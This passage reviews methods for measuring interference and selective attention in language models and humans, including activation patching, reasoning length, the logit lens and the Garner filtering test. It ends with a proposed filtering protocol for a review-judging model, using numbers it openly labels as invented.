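A more general weakness is that S compares only two words. A glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" could reasonably lead a model to offer "tree" as a related word, and S would not reflect that. The study did not test what models write when they can answer freely, so it measures how strongly the usual meaning influences them rather than how often they would get a redefined term wrong.

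### Lowering the lure is not enough

A smaller margin can mean that the lure has gained support or that the target has lost it. Wang's second experiment separated the two by changing the models' internal states. An *activation* is the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer of the network. In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt, stores some of its activations, and writes them over the corresponding ones while the model processes another prompt. Here the stored activations came from the neutral version of an item and went into the conflict version. If they carry what the conflict disrupted, the margin should return to its neutral level:

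recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin).

A recovery of 1 means that the patch restored the whole margin, and 0 means that it changed nothing.

The experiment used five models with 1 billion to 2 billion parameters and only the definitions that give a word its opposite meaning, such as "small" defined as "big". Wang patched three positions: the word being defined ("small"), the meaning the prompt gives it ("big"), and the defined word where it appears again in the question. Patching all three gave an average recovery between 0.92 and 1.06, depending on the model. Patching the best pair of positions at the same layer gave between 0.59 and 0.89.

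The similarity between the prompts helps explain the high figures. The neutral and conflict prompts differ only in the defined word, which occurs twice, so overwriting both occurrences in an early layer is nearly the same as giving the model the neutral prompt.

In the more informative test, Wang left those two patches in place but took the activation for "big" from a different item, such as one that defines "hot" as "cold". Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model. Average recovery was below zero in every model, meaning the patched models did worse than unpatched ones.

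In the base version of Gemma-2-2B, the matching patch lowered the lure's score by 3.7 nats and raised the target's by 0.2, so the target's margin over the lure grew by 3.9. The mismatched patch lowered the lure's score by more, 6.0 nats, but it also lowered the target's by 8.0, so the margin shrank by 2.0. Judged by the lure's score alone, the mismatched patch would have seemed more effective.

A fairly simple explanation for the target's loss is that an activation from the hot-and-cold item probably carries the word "cold", which would leave the model without a definition that supports "big". Wang acknowledges that a cleaner test would use donor items with the same target. The experiment also cannot explain why a stronger ordinary preference goes with more interference, because opposites don't show that relation.

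Its lesson for measurement doesn't depend on either point. An instruction such as "ignore the usual meaning" could make the lure less likely without helping the model find the answer, if it also makes the target less likely. A tester can check for this by reporting both log-probabilities alongside the margin.

### The length of written reasoning

For models that reason before answering, the number of reasoning tokens seems to be the closest equivalent of thinking time. Providers of some closed models report this count, so researchers can use it without open weights or the text of the reasoning. Using it as a score assumes that a model writes more when a problem is harder for it.

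There is good evidence that reasoning models often produce longer reasoning on problems that take people longer to solve. In the MIT study *The cost of thinking*, Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems of seven kinds, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that, in that study, the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's reasoning length and people's response times averaged 0.57 within a kind of problem and was 0.97 across the seven kinds. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) extends the comparison to dilemmas in content moderation.

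*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) reports the result closest to a congruity effect. Lee and Lai adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words more slowly when the pairing of categories goes against a familiar association. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used more reasoning tokens when the pairing went against the association than when it fitted.

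Reasoning length has been a weaker substitute for reaction time on simple perceptual or intuitive judgments, which include selective attention tests. The reasoning models in the letter flanker task wrote as much about congruent rows as about incongruent ones. Chen and colleagues asked people and models which of two options was closer in meaning to an Italian word or an invented one, such as *troganerio*. They calculated the correlation between reasoning length and human response time for each combination of two models, two prompts and two experiments. One of the eight correlations was statistically significant, at 0.28, but eight tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. Each correlation used only 50 items, however, so the tests could have missed a modest relation.

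Some of the agreement with human times may come from the length of the problems. People need more time to read a longer question, and a model may write more because it has more to restate. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), item length correlated at 0.67 with human response time. Reasoning length was still related to response time after controlling for item length, at least for the model GPT-OSS-120B. A flanker test can avoid this problem by using the same number of letters in congruent and incongruent rows.

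A more serious objection is that the model may not need the tokens to solve the problems. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much reasoning GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of de Varda's tasks, and in one condition removed it altogether. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models have simply learned from training examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions.

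Hu and Wang reply that reasoning length follows difficulty in finer detail than this account predicts. They compared easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as sums without and with carrying, or one-digit and two-digit problems. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Hu and Wang's tally includes any comparison where the harder version took more tokens, even if the difference was only a few.

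Their other main finding, that the match with human times was the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort, is weaker. On arithmetic, the setting made almost no difference to how much the models wrote. As they note, a stable match means little if the setting did not change how much the models reasoned.

The dispute matters less for an attention test than for a theory of human reasoning. Extra tokens on incongruent trials would show that the conflict affected the model, even if the model could have answered without them, but not that the conflict made the answer harder to reach. Training also affects the count. According to Hu and Wang, the correlation between token counts and human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34 in models that had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. Two models' token counts may therefore differ because of how each learned to write rather than how well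 each ignores distraction.

Errors also distort the count. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), Wang reanalysed de Varda's data on the coloured-grid puzzles. Models reasoned longer on problems that took people longer, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. On the same puzzle, people who succeeded had spent more time than those who failed, whereas models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Before allowing for difficulty, the failed attempts were about twice as long. They also contained more hedges, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful attempts of the same length. On a task about relations between items, whether the models' failed or successful attempts were longer depended on how Wang set up the comparison.

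If a model gets 40% of incongruent rows wrong but almost no congruent ones, the average token count for incongruent rows will include many long, incorrect responses. The difference in token counts then partly reflects the difference in accuracy. Comparing only correct trials, as psychologists commonly do with response times, removes that overlap.

### The layer at which the answer appears

A transformer normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion to earlier layers, showing which answer the model would give if it stopped at each one. Testers can then use the layer where an answer appears in place of reaction time, assuming that answers which appear in later layers were harder to reach. The method requires open weights.

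In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) computed the log-probability margin at every layer for questions with a tempting wrong answer. When asked for the capital of Illinois, for example, a model has to choose Springfield over the much larger Chicago. They derived two scores from the margin. *Time to decision* is the layer from which the margin stays at or above zero through the final layer. *Change of mind* is the model's strongest preference for the wrong answer at any layer, minus any preference for it that remains at the final layer.

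Suppose a six-layer model has margins of −0.5, −2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0. Its time to decision is layer 4, and its change of mind is 2.0. If the last margin were −1.5 instead, the model would end up wrong, its change of mind would be only 0.5, and its time to decision would default to the last layer.

They tested 18 text models, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Time to decision was generally longer for questions with a tempting wrong answer than for comparable questions without one. Change of mind was generally higher too, except on the tasks involving gender stereotypes and logical arguments. On the questions about capitals, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B tended to favour the tempting city in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones. GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the wrong city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the right one. Neither showed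 a change of mind, so a low score on that measure can come from a very good model or a very poor one.

The layer scores also helped predict how people handled the same items. The human measures included response times, the number of backspaces people typed, and the path of the mouse cursor as they decided whether a whale was a mammal or a fish. In many combinations of model and task, adding a layer score to the final layer's probabilities improved the prediction. In many others, the layer scores explained almost none of the variation between items. Larger models did not consistently predict better. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary reading, relating the layer at which a model resolves a word to the time people spend on it.

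An answer may be present in a model well before the logit lens can detect it, because intermediate layers do not have to store information in the form that the final step expects. The *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers the logit lens because it shows how close a layer is to a readable answer, whereas the tuned lens estimates what that layer's activations will become after further processing. The two lenses can therefore give different layers for the same decision. Hu and colleagues checked their results with the tuned lens on the models that had one available and found a similar pattern.

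A layer is also not a unit of time. The model runs through all its layers even if the right answer ranks first from the third layer on, and layer 20 means something different in a 24-layer network than in an 80-layer one. Dividing the layer number by the total number of layers makes the figures easier to compare, but the halfway points of two networks may still not correspond.

In a flanker test, neutral rows such as TTCTT make a better baseline than congruent rows. Every letter in a congruent row is assigned to the correct key, so the correct answer may score higher than the wrong one in an early layer, before the model has located the centre letter. Some of the gap between congruent and incongruent rows would then be the time needed to find that letter. In a neutral row, the correct answer cannot score higher until the model has picked out the C.

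## The Garner filtering test in people

All of these scores compare one kind of trial with another. Garner filtering compares whole blocks of trials. The blocks are meant to differ only in how the property that people are told to ignore varies.

### Blocks, trials and formulas

Fitousi used the test to find out whether people can judge the emotion of a face while ignoring its gender. The faces were angry men, angry women, happy men and happy women. On each trial, a person saw one face and pressed a key for "angry" or "happy" as quickly as possible. The table shows a short, made-up series of trials for each block. The correct answers come in the same order in every block, so the blocks differ only in the gender of the faces.

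| Trial | Right answer | Baseline | Filtering | Positively correlated | Negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | angry | man | woman | man | woman |
| 2 | happy | man | man | woman | man |
| 3 | happy | man | man | woman | man |
| 4 | angry | man | man | man | woman |
| 5 | happy | man | woman | woman | man |
| 6 | angry | man | man | man | woman |
| 7 | angry | man | woman | man | woman |
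| 8 | happy | man | woman | woman | man |

A second baseline block shows only women. Together, the two baseline blocks contain the same four kinds of face as the filtering block, in the same proportions. In the filtering block, half of the angry faces and half of the happy faces are men, so gender doesn't predict the answer. In a *correlated block*, a person could get every trial right by looking only at gender. The correlation is positive when the pairing fits the stereotype of angry men and happy women, and negative when the pairing is reversed.

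The experimenter averages the response times for each type of block and calculates three differences:

Garner interference = mean time in filtering − mean time in baseline

redundancy gain = mean time in baseline − mean time in correlated

Stroop-like effect = mean time in negatively correlated − mean time in positively correlated

Suppose someone averages 560 milliseconds in the baseline block, 590 in the filtering block, 530 in the positively correlated block and 550 in the negatively correlated block. Garner interference is filtering minus baseline, or 30 milliseconds. The two correlated blocks average 540, which is 20 milliseconds faster than baseline, so the redundancy gain is 20. The Stroop-like effect is the difference between the two correlated blocks, also 20. The experimenter can compare error rates in the same way. The experimenter then repeats the test with people judging gender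 and ignoring emotion, because the two directions can give different results.

### Integral, separable and mixed cases

Garner defined the two main kinds of dimension by the order of the mean times:

integral: correlated < baseline < filtering

separable: correlated = baseline = filtering

People judging hue respond more slowly when saturation varies at random and faster when it varies in step with hue. When they judge colour and shape varies, neither kind of variation affects their speed. People who can ignore shape completely also get no help from it when it reveals the colour.

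The speed test for this distinction goes back to experiments that Garner and Felfoldy published in 1970. *The Many Faces of Garner Interference* (Burns, 2014) describes their four sets of stimuli, each of which combined two values of one dimension with two values of another. When the dimensions were the brightness and saturation of a single colour chip, people showed both Garner interference and a redundancy gain, whichever dimension they judged. When one chip varied in brightness and a chip beside it varied in saturation, response times did not differ significantly between blocks. Brightness and saturation are therefore not always integral, and people can ignore one of them when it belongs to a different object.

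Explaining interference by calling two dimensions integral is circular if the interference is the only evidence that they are integral. Garner therefore wanted several independent tests to agree, an approach known as *converging operations*. *Half a century of research on Garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction* (Algom and Fitousi, 2016) describes this approach as the basis of the definition.

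One of the other tests asks people how different two stimuli look. Suppose that two stimuli differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on the other. There are two simple ways to combine these into an overall difference d:

sum of the differences: d = 3 + 4 = 7

straight-line distance: d = √(3² + 4²) = 5

Judgments of separable dimensions, such as the size and tilt of a parallelogram, fit the sum better, as if people assessed each difference and added them up. Judgments of brightness and saturation fit the straight-line distance, as if people saw a single overall difference. Burns reports that Hyman and Well confirmed this contrast within one group of people in 1967. A year later they found that judgments of brightness and saturation fit the sum better when the two were on separate patches, which agrees with the speed results for two chips.

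Some pairs fit neither definition because they are *asymmetric*, meaning that one dimension interferes with the other but not the reverse. Fitousi cites a study by Atkinson and colleagues in which random changes of gender slowed judgments of emotion, but random changes of emotion did not slow judgments of gender. Similarly, people can judge the pitch of a spoken syllable while ignoring its first consonant, but changes in pitch slow them down when they judge the consonant. Burns connects this with Garner's idea about which property can exist without the other. A plain tone has a pitch and no consonant, but a spoken consonant always comes with a pitch.

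Other pairs show interference without redundancy gain. Pomerantz and Garner showed people two brackets, each of which could face either way, and asked them to judge one and ignore the other. Random changes in the ignored bracket slowed people down, but they were no faster when it changed in step with the judged one. Burns suggests that people were responding to a property of the pair as a whole, since only "()" forms a closed shape. That arrangement was the easiest of the four to tell from the others, whether it differed from them by one bracket or both.

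### Whose face, and which expression?

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Discriminability effect on Garner interference*, found that facial identity and expression can look like integral, separable or asymmetric dimensions, depending on which faces the experimenter chooses. People judged either who was in a photograph or whether the person looked happy or angry. Earlier studies had often found that identity interferes with judgments of expression but not the reverse, and some researchers concluded that people perceive identity independently of expression.

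Wang and colleagues suspected that the difficulty of the two judgments was responsible. They made identity easy to judge by pairing a long face with a round one, and hard by pairing two faces of similar shape. They made expression easy to judge by pairing an open-mouthed smile with a closed-mouthed angry face, and hard by closing the mouth in both. They confirmed with separate groups of people that the hard judgments took longer. They also removed the hair from the photographs so that nobody could identify the men by hairstyle.

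Each experiment used eight photographs, with two versions of each man's happy and angry face. People saw every photograph 24 times in each type of block, for a total of 192 baseline trials, split into two halves, and 192 filtering trials. Twelve people judged expression and another twelve judged identity. The table gives their mean times in milliseconds, with Garner interference in brackets.

| Expression | Identity | Judging expression: baseline, filtering | Judging identity: baseline, filtering |
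|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Easy | 512, 558 (46) | 473, 479 (6) |
| Easy | Hard | 453, 462 (9) | 517, 538 (21) |
| Hard | Hard | 529, 545 (16) | 579, 620 (41) |
| Easy | Easy | 498, 499 (1) | 495, 502 (7) |

The four differences of 16 milliseconds or more were statistically significant, and the four below 10 were not. Interference appeared when, and only when, the values of the judged property were hard to tell apart. The first row shows the familiar asymmetry, and the second shows the reverse.

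These effects did not appear in error rates. When both judgments were hard, errors in judging expression went from 1.9% in baseline to 1.8% in filtering, and errors in judging identity went from 1.8% to 2.4%. Neither change was significant, nor was any change in errors in the other three experiments.

Difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. At baseline, people in the last row took 498 milliseconds to judge an "easy" expression, only 14 milliseconds less than people in the first row took to judge a "hard" one. Yet interference was 1 millisecond in the last row and 46 in the first. In the third row, expression took longer to judge at baseline than in the first row but showed less interference. The experiments used different people and partly different faces, and with only twelve people in each group, some of this unevenness could be due to chance.

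Burns describes similar results from Melara and Mounts, who used colour words in coloured ink. They could make Garner interference appear, disappear or reverse direction by changing how easily people could tell the words or the colours apart. Someone who finds that property A disrupts judgments of property B, but not the reverse, should therefore check that the two judgments are about equally hard before concluding anything about how people process A and B in general.

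### A congruity effect without Garner interference

A Stroop effect and Garner interference can each occur without the other, because a Stroop effect is a difference between kinds of stimulus, such as angry men and angry women, while Garner interference is a difference between blocks that contain the same stimuli.

Garner interference and the congruity effect can each occur without the other. Suppose a person judging emotion takes 480 milliseconds for faces that fit the stereotype and 520 for faces that go against it, in both the baseline and filtering blocks. The congruity effect in response time is 40 milliseconds, but both blocks average 500, so Garner interference is zero. The baseline block contains the congruity effect too, because even when every face is a man's, the angry faces fit the stereotype and the happy ones do not. Now suppose that every kind of face takes 500 milliseconds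 in baseline and 540 in filtering. Garner interference is then 40 milliseconds, and the congruity effect is zero.

Le Gal and Bruce found something close to the first pattern with angry and surprised faces. In Fitousi's account of their experiment, random changes in either gender or emotion did not slow judgments of the other. Within the blocks, though, people responded faster to angry men and surprised women than to angry women and surprised men.

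This congruity effect may not be a failure of attention. Surprise raises the eyebrows, and women on average have a greater distance between brow and eyelid. Anger lowers the brows, which makes a face look more like a man's. A surprised woman may look more surprised than a surprised man, so people could respond faster to her without attending to her gender. Stereotypes could also produce the effect by influencing people's decisions. Mean response times alone cannot separate the two explanations, so Fitousi combined the Garner test with general recognition theory, a mathematical model that distinguishes effects on perception from effects on decisions.

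A similar result comes from sound and vision, where shared facial features cannot explain it. *Interpreting Garner interference* describes an experiment in which 32 people judged whether a tone was rising or falling in pitch while ignoring something that moved up or down on a screen. They also did the reverse task. Matching directions gave a strong advantage in both tasks, but neither showed Garner interference. The flanker experiment with coloured bars described earlier had a similar outcome.

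Hue and saturation are an example of the opposite case, since they produce Garner interference without any conflict.

### Why the filtering block is slower

Garner's explanation was that the irrelevant dimension attracts attention because it varies. But Burns points out that the filtering block differs from the baseline block in other ways. In the simplest version of the test, the filtering block has four stimuli instead of two. If the blocks are equally long, each stimulus appears half as often in the filtering block, which could leave a weaker memory of it. People also know less about which stimulus is coming next.

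A baseline block with only two stimuli also allows a shortcut. Participants can press the same key again when the face stays the same and switch keys when it changes, without judging emotion. This fails in the filtering block, where an angry woman may follow an angry man, so the face changes but the correct key does not. The shortcut would not have worked for Wang and colleagues' participants either, because each half of their baseline block had two photographs for each answer.

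None of these differences can be enough by itself to slow the filtering block. With Garner and Felfoldy's two-chip stimuli, the number of stimuli also rose from two in a baseline block to four in filtering, and the shortcut was just as available in baseline. Yet the filtering block was not significantly slower. Any explanation based on the number of stimuli therefore needs a reason why the number matters for one chip but not for two.

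*The nature of Garner interference* (Niv, Moran and Algom, 2022) raised the further possibility that filtering adds irrelevant *information*. In a block of men, a face tells the viewer nothing new about gender. When men and women are equally likely, each face tells the viewer which of the two it is, and taking that in might take time. Niv and colleagues designed a new condition, the *roving baseline*, to separate the effect of this information from the effect of variation. Their analysis and two experiments supported variation as the cause, and they found no evidence that information or the number of stimuli contributed.

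In *Garner Interference Is Not Solely Driven By Stimulus Uncertainty*, Burns tested the number of stimuli in a different way. Thirty people classified colour patches by hue, brightness or saturation. When they judged whether patches were blue or purple, for example, only hue varied in baseline. In filtering, either brightness or saturation varied as well. In a new condition, correlated filtering, both varied together, for instance with every dark patch vivid and every light patch dull. This condition had four colours, as filtering did, but two irrelevant dimensions varied instead of one. People took an average of 454 milliseconds to respond in baseline, 511 in filtering and 530 in correlated filtering.

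The number of stimuli stayed at four, so it cannot explain the last 19 milliseconds. They might come from the number of varying dimensions or from the greater distance between colours that share an answer, since a dark, vivid blue differs more from a light, dull blue than from a light, vivid one. Both are forms of irrelevant variation. Burns also cites an experiment in which Melara and Mounts added intermediate values of the irrelevant dimension. This increased the number of stimuli but reduced interference, presumably because the average change from one trial to the next became smaller.

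The evidence is mixed. In Burns's dissertation, letting a second irrelevant dimension vary often made people *faster*, with both colour patches and faces. None of the existing models predicts this. *Decomposing the Garner interference paradigm* (2010) reports three experiments on the pitch, loudness and location of sounds. The results suggested that greater uncertainty about the stimulus always has an effect, but irrelevant variation need not.

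### Carry-over from the previous trial

Fitousi (2022), in *What Causes Garner Interference*, proposes instead that Garner interference comes solely from what people store on one trial and retrieve on the next. On this account, when people see an angry man, they briefly store "angry" and "man" together. If the next face is an angry woman, "angry" brings back the stored pair, but "man" no longer fits, and sorting out the mismatch takes time. Psychologists call this delay a *partial repetition cost*. It is smaller or absent when both properties repeat or both change.

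*Dimensional Interaction is Driven by Feature Integration* (Fitousi, 2023) reports two findings that support the idea. Large Garner interference went with large partial repetition costs for integral dimensions, such as brightness and saturation, but not for separable ones. Both effects also shrank as the pause between trials grew longer. The correlation could arise because both effects depend on a third factor, such as how strongly the dimensions combine in perception. The effect of the pause is better evidence, because the experimenter controlled the pause and because a longer one should not help a person whose only difficulty is separating two properties of the face on the screen.

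The word "solely" is harder to defend. In a filtering block, the irrelevant dimension keeps its previous value on about half of the trials and changes on the rest, so the mean time is halfway between the times for these two kinds of trial. Garner interference can therefore be split into two parts:

Garner interference = (repeat trials in filtering − baseline) + ½ × (change trials in filtering − repeat trials in filtering)

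In a baseline block, the irrelevant dimension repeats on every trial. If carry-over from the previous trial were the only cause of the interference, repeat trials in filtering should take as long as baseline trials, and the first part should be zero. In Burns's colour experiment, repeat trials in filtering took 499 milliseconds, compared with 454 in baseline, and change trials took 27 milliseconds longer than repeat trials. The first part is therefore 45 milliseconds and the second about 13. Their sum is within two milliseconds of the observed interference of 57.

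Most of the slowdown was present even when the irrelevant dimension had not changed since the previous trial. Fitousi's account could explain some of this if stored pairs from several trials back still have an effect. Otherwise, something must slow people throughout the block. Burns suggests that people may process a dimension only in blocks where it varies, and then keep processing it even on trials where it stays the same. Variation would then be the main cause, as Niv and colleagues argue, and carry-over from the last trial would add a smaller delay.

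### Independent processes can produce the same pattern

Researchers often take interference and a redundancy gain as proof that people process the two dimensions together. In the dissertation, Burns argues that this does not follow, because models with two separate processes that do not affect each other can produce both results.

The redundancy gain is the easier one to reproduce. Suppose that judging emotion takes 400 milliseconds on half of the trials and 600 on the other half, and that judging gender does too, independently. Each process averages 500 milliseconds. In a correlated block, either property gives the right answer, so a person can respond as soon as one process finishes. At least one of them will take only 400 milliseconds on three quarters of the trials, so the average falls to

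¾ × 400 + ¼ × 600 = 450 milliseconds.

That is a redundancy gain of 50 milliseconds without any interaction between the two processes. The person has only stopped ignoring gender, which is sensible when gender indicates the correct answer. Maddox and Ashby found such gains even with dimensions that count as separable.

Separate processes can also produce interference. If people perceive each stimulus less precisely when any of four might appear, they will take longer to judge emotion in the filtering block, even though the process that handles gender never affects the one that handles emotion. The two processes might also share a limited supply of effort, so each slows down when both are active. In that second case, attention has still failed in practice, because people are spending effort on something they were told to ignore. Garner interference can therefore be good evidence that people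 did not fully ignore a property, but it does not show that they perceive the two properties as one.

Many recent studies leave out the correlated blocks because a redundancy gain is hard to interpret. Burns points out that without these blocks, researchers cannot distinguish pairs like the brackets from integral ones. Amishav and Kimchi, for example, found that changes in the features of a face interfered with judgments of the spacing between them, and vice versa. Without correlated blocks, we cannot tell from their results whether features and spacing are integral or whether people were responding to some property of the whole face.

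## A filtering test for a language model

Literature searches up to December 2026 found no published Garner filtering test of a language model. The test described here is therefore a proposal, and all the numbers for the model that judges reviews are invented.

The most similar published studies measure conflict. *CogBattery* includes Stroop and flanker tasks but no Garner task. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared congruent and incongruent blocks in a version of the Implicit Association Test. On items about gender and careers, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the required answer 8.6 percentage points less often in incongruent blocks than in congruent ones, while GPT-5 showed hardly any difference.

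### Why separate calls always give zero

The simplest way to build the test would be to sort the shop's reviews into a formal set, an informal set and a mixed set, send each review to the model in its own call, and compare the accuracies. Suppose the model judges the reviews with these accuracies:

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | .96 | .90 |
| Negative reviews | .88 | .94 |
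| Average | .92 | .92 |

The formal and informal sets are the two baselines, and both average .92. The mixed set is the filtering condition, with a quarter of its reviews from each cell, so its accuracy is

(.96 + .90 + .88 + .94) / 4 = .92.

Garner interference in accuracy is baseline accuracy minus filtering accuracy, or .92 − .92 = 0. But formality raises the share of reviews the model labels "positive" by six percentage points, from 48% of informal reviews to 54% of formal ones. The model labels 96% of the formal positive reviews and 12% of the formal negative ones "positive", compared with 90% and 6% for informal reviews.

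The same four cells give a congruity effect. This model leans towards "positive" when a review is formal, so formal positive and informal negative reviews count as congruent:

congruent: (.96 + .94) / 2 = .95

incongruent: (.90 + .88) / 2 = .89

congruity effect: .95 − .89 = .06.

Only the model's own behaviour determines which reviews are congruent, because formality does not match "positive" in the way that the word RED matches red ink. A tester who chose the pairing after seeing the results could never get a negative effect. To avoid this, the tester can use half of the reviews to choose the congruent pairing and the other half to measure the effect.

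The result would be zero whatever the particular numbers were. In a separate call, the model receives only the instruction and one review, and this text is the same whichever set the review belongs to. The model's expected accuracy on the review is therefore the same too, so its expected accuracy on the mixed set must equal the average of the two baselines. Formality still changes six answers in every hundred, so the zero is not evidence that the model ignores it.

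Correlated blocks have the same problem. The model would score .95 on a set in which all positive reviews are formal and all negative ones informal, and .89 on a set with the reverse pairing. The average is again .92, so the redundancy gain is zero. A tester who ran only the first pairing would report a redundancy gain of .03, when that difference is part of the congruity effect.

Separate calls are still useful for checking the materials. If interference in these calls exceeds what chance would produce, the reviews or the instructions must differ between the mixed set and the baselines.

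If the shop sends each review in its own call, it can already tell from the four accuracies how much formality matters. But Temkit (2026) notes in *AMEL* that companies often run many items through one conversation to save tokens. A real filtering test needs many reviews in one conversation, so that earlier reviews can affect later answers.

### Interference in a shared conversation

Suppose the model now judges a long series of reviews in one conversation. Its accuracy stays at .92 when all the reviews have the same style but falls to .87 when the style varies. Garner interference is .92 − .87 = .05. In Burns's experiment with colour patches, people's accuracy fell from 94.5% in baseline to 92.2% in filtering. According to *Testing separability and independence of perceptual dimensions with general recognition theory* (2016), human accuracy is usually at ceiling in both blocks, so most human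 studies rely on response times.

The same drop of .05 can come from quite different changes in the four cells:

| | Baseline | Filtering: equal losses | Filtering: style matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, formal | .96 | .91 | .96 |
| Positive, informal | .90 | .85 | .80 |
| Negative, formal | .88 | .83 | .78 |
| Negative, informal | .94 | .89 | .94 |
| Average | .92 | .87 | .87 |
| Congruity effect | .06 | .06 | .16 |

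When the losses are equal, the model judges every kind of review less accurately, but formality affects its answers no more than before. In the last column, accuracy is unchanged on congruent reviews and falls by ten points on each kind of incongruent review. Varying the style has made the model rely on style more. A tester who reported only the interference would miss this difference.

There is some evidence that earlier items affect a model's later judgments. Temkit asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier items with their verdicts. A model's most common answer to an item differed between these two conditions in 15.3% of cases. Even earlier verdicts split equally between "yes" and "no" changed the rate of "no" answers by about ten percentage points.

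The direction of that change is unclear. Temkit describes it as a shift towards "no", but the negative score for balanced histories means, by the paper's definition, that "no" became less common. In a follow-up on code review, the token probabilities of two models also moved towards "yes".

Whatever the direction of the effect, any conversation history can change a model's answers, so a filtering conversation needs a baseline that is also a conversation. If the baseline came from separate calls, the effect of merely having a history would look like Garner interference.

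### The protocol

The materials are 96 reviews, half positive and half negative, each written in a formal and an informal version. That makes 192 texts. The model judges them in four pairs of conversations:

| Pair | One conversation | The other conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All 96 reviews formal | All 96 reviews informal |
| Roving baseline | Alternating runs of 24 formal and 24 informal reviews | The same runs with the styles swapped |
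| Filtering | Half formal and half informal, in random order | Each review in its other style |
| Correlated | Positive reviews formal, negative ones informal | Positive reviews informal, negative ones formal |

Each pair contains all 192 texts exactly once. Each review keeps its place in the series, so the right answers come in the same order in all eight conversations. Only the styles of the surrounding reviews differ, so the four pairs would have the same expected accuracy if each text were sent in a separate call. The tester then repeats the whole set with the reviews in a new order.

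Block length varies across human experiments. Lin and Little (2017), in *Sequential Effects in the Garner Tasks*, used blocks of 120 scored trials, while a ready-made script by Borchert (2013) uses 24. Burns gave people 80 trials in each baseline block and 160 in each filtering block, so that every colour patch appeared equally often. With a model, the blocks should be the same length, because every trial adds text to the conversation and longer inputs can lower accuracy by themselves.

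The first review in a conversation has no history, so it cannot show interference. In Temkit's main experiment, five earlier items had as much effect as fifty, which suggests that a short warm-up is enough. The tester could leave the first eight reviews of every conversation unscored, much as Burns, in the dissertation, dropped the first 16 trials of each block.

In human tests, the filtering block usually has more stimuli than the baseline. A model can judge 96 different reviews in every block, which removes this difference. Using each review only once per conversation also stops the model from looking up its earlier answer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a related risk, that a score left over from an earlier evaluation will influence a model's new one.

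The **roving baseline** condition takes its name and purpose from Niv and colleagues, but the details here are specific to language models. The style changes only three times in the conversation, compared with about 50 times in a filtering conversation, but both conversations end up with equal numbers of formal and informal reviews. Accuracy should stay near the baseline's .92 if changes from one review to the next cause the interference, and fall towards .87 if a mixture of styles anywhere in the conversation is enough to cause it.

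**Correlated blocks.** Both pairings are necessary because, as the separate calls showed, one pairing alone mixes the redundancy gain with the congruity effect. Correlated blocks can also show whether the model learns a link between style and verdict. After a long run of reviews in which every formal one was positive, the tester presents a formal negative one. If accuracy on such reviews is .88 after a baseline history but .70 after the correlated history, the model has learned to use formality as a clue.

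If the model's own answers stay in the conversation, its mistakes can lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this *self-conditioning* and reports that models kept going for longer on a many-step task when they could see fewer of their earlier turns. In a filtering test, self-conditioning would magnify a small effect. For example, varying the style might lower the score by two points directly, and the resulting errors might lower it by another three.

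The main version of the test should therefore fill in the right answer after every earlier review. All the conversations then contain the same earlier answers, and an error on one review cannot affect the next. A second version keeps the model's own answers, as a shop's system would. If interference is .02 with the right answers filled in and .05 with the model's own, self-conditioning is a likely source of the extra .03. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier research found that letting models reason before answering removed self-conditioning. If that holds here, the two versions should give similar results with reasoning on.

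**Feedback.** Human studies differ in how they give feedback. Burns played a tone after every response, Lin and Little told people only about their errors during scored trials, and Borchert's script gives feedback only in practice. A model should get no feedback in scored trials, because feedback on errors would add more text to conversations with more errors. Filling in the right answers gives the model similar information, but in the same amount in every block.

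In people, a property that is easy to judge tends to interfere with judging a harder one, so the tester should make the two equally difficult. To compare their difficulty, the tester has the model judge the verdict in conversations where the style is constant, and the style in conversations where the verdict is constant. If the model gets 92% of verdicts right but 99% of styles, style is easier to judge. The tester can then make the styles less distinct, for example by replacing the most formal wording with the middle level of the scale that Yu and colleagues used.

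The tester has to measure difficulty on the model itself, because human judgments of difficulty may not apply. Temkit labelled some items as ambiguous, but in 79% of cases a model gave the same answer every time it was shown the item alone. History had roughly twice as large an effect on items a model was actually uncertain about. If the model gets nearly everything right, log-probability margins may reveal interference that accuracy misses.

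Once the difficulties match, the tester should also run the whole test in reverse, with the model judging formality and ignoring the verdict. This would show whether interference is symmetric and confirm that the model can tell the two styles apart. In the reversed test, the baseline conversations have to hold the verdict constant and vary the style, so one would contain only positive reviews and the other only negative ones. The runs in the roving baseline would alternate between positive and negative reviews. To keep 96 different reviews in every conversation, the tester would need 96 positive and 96 negative ones.

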